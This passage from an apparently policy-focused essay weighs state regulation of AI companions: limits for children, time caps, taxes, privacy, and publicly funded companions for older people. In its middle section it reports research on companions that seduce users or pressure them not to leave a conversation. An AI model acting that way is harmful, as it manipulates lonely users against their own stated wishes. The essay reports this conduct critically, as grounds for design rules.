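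But most of these trials measured loneliness instead of hours, and a club could raise H without making anyone less lonely. They also had mostly older participants, and none tested whether people who gained human company talked to AI less. The trial by Li and colleagues comes closest to comparing human company with AI, and in it only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness.

### The case for state action

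The case for acting is clearest for children, who have less judgement and are still learning how to make friends. However, the long-term effects of AI companions on them are unknown. The evidence on social media is also less clear than its regulation suggests. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small associations between social media and adolescents' mental health.

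The more a rule takes away, the stronger the evidence a government should need to adopt it. Requiring a companion to respond properly to a suicidal child, or forbidding it to seduce one, takes away nothing of value, so these rules are justified even if companions do the average child no harm. A complete ban needs better evidence because it also stops a shy 15-year-old from practising a conversation with an AI before trying it with a classmate. Until that evidence exists, default time limits that parents can change are a reasonable compromise, and little would be lost if they failed.

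Another reason is that companies may manipulate people's choices. In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari, two AI researchers at MIT, argue that the danger of AI companions is seduction. They ask whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with something so skilled at pleasing them, especially when many would otherwise have nobody.

That goes too far if it means that no adult can consent. Lonely people also fall in love with charming humans, and the law rightly lets them. But a more specific kind of manipulation, pressuring users to stay when they try to leave, is a good reason for rules. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who kept writing after a manipulative reply still said they wanted to leave. Stopping companions from pressuring them would help them do what they had already chosen. This reasoning would not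 justify limiting someone who wants to talk for three hours to a companion that lets her leave whenever she likes.

The main argument for influencing adults' total time with AI is that people who stay home with an AI companion leave their friends with less company. Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms others, so that its price reflects the harm.

A tax on AI companions alone would treat them as worse than watching television at home or working late, which make people just as unavailable to others. The harm also varies widely between people. A sociable man who stops going to his football club may cause the team to fold, while a bedridden woman who talks to an AI takes nothing from anyone. Subsidising the football club deals with the problem more directly, because it rewards people for turning up, whatever they would otherwise be doing.

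### The case for restraint

Most adults would regard a legal limit on whom they may talk to at home as a serious intrusion, and the objection still applies when they are talking to an AI. A state that could count these conversations would be close to being able to read them, and people confess things to companions that they tell nobody else.

Caps on time with AI companions would also take the largest share of company from people who have the least. Under a limit of 30 minutes a day, a woman who spends an hour with AI and 15 minutes with people would lose 40% of her company, which would fall from 75 minutes to 45. Someone who spends an hour with AI and two hours with people would lose only 17%. An exemption for disabled or isolated people would help, but they would have to prove their disability or isolation to an official.

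Officials also don't know the right share, and there may not be one. An AI share of 80% could describe a student who has stopped seeing her friends or a housebound man who had nobody to talk to in the evening before. A national target would treat the two alike. It could also reward bad policy, since closing every companion service would reduce the share to zero without giving anyone more time with other people. If a government wants a target, time spent with people and the number of people who have nobody to confide in would both be better.

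These objections have little force against design rules or support for human contact. Few users would miss a companion's pleas not to leave if a rule banned them, and joining a state-funded choir is voluntary. Governments can still waste money on clubs that nobody attends, but people can ignore those clubs more easily than they can ignore a bad law.

Public opinion gives a government more freedom to set limits for children than for adults. In the Australian survey, just over two thirds of parents supported the age limit both before it began and three months later. Opposition was 23% before and 21% afterwards. Almost half worried that the limit wouldn't work well for every child. eSafety has not yet asked the children whether they support it, but on average they thought 13.6 was the right age for a social media account, while their parents said about 15. The parents were supporting a limit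 on social media, not AI companions, and none of them would lose an account. Adults might feel very differently about a cap on their own use of AI companions, and there seem to be few good surveys on this.

### When the state provides the companion

Some governments are trying to increase the time people spend with AI. Local authorities in South Korea have given thousands of talking dolls called Hyodol to older people who live alone. New York has run the companion programme for older adults described earlier, and China's rules encourage companies to develop AI companions for older people.

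This can be good policy even though it raises the AI share. Someone who spends 15 minutes a day with people and gains 30 with a companion goes from 0% to 67%, and may be glad of the company. The risk is that a council will pay for a companion and then cut visits from people. Suppose an old man's only company is a volunteer who visits for two hours a week, or 17 minutes a day. If he also spends 30 minutes a day with an AI, his AI share is 64%. If the council then cancels the visits because he has the AI to talk to, his share rises to 100% and he loses his only human company. The council's figures on user satisfaction might not show that loss.

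A cheaper device may also provide much of the benefit. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports a study of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some received Paro, the robot seal mentioned earlier, some received the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had their usual care. People looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one, but it did not clearly do more for their mood or agitation. A conversational companion can do far more than Paro, so it might do better. Before a health service buys one for every patient, it should compare the companion with something simple, such as a weekly phone call from a person, and count how many visitors the patients have afterwards.
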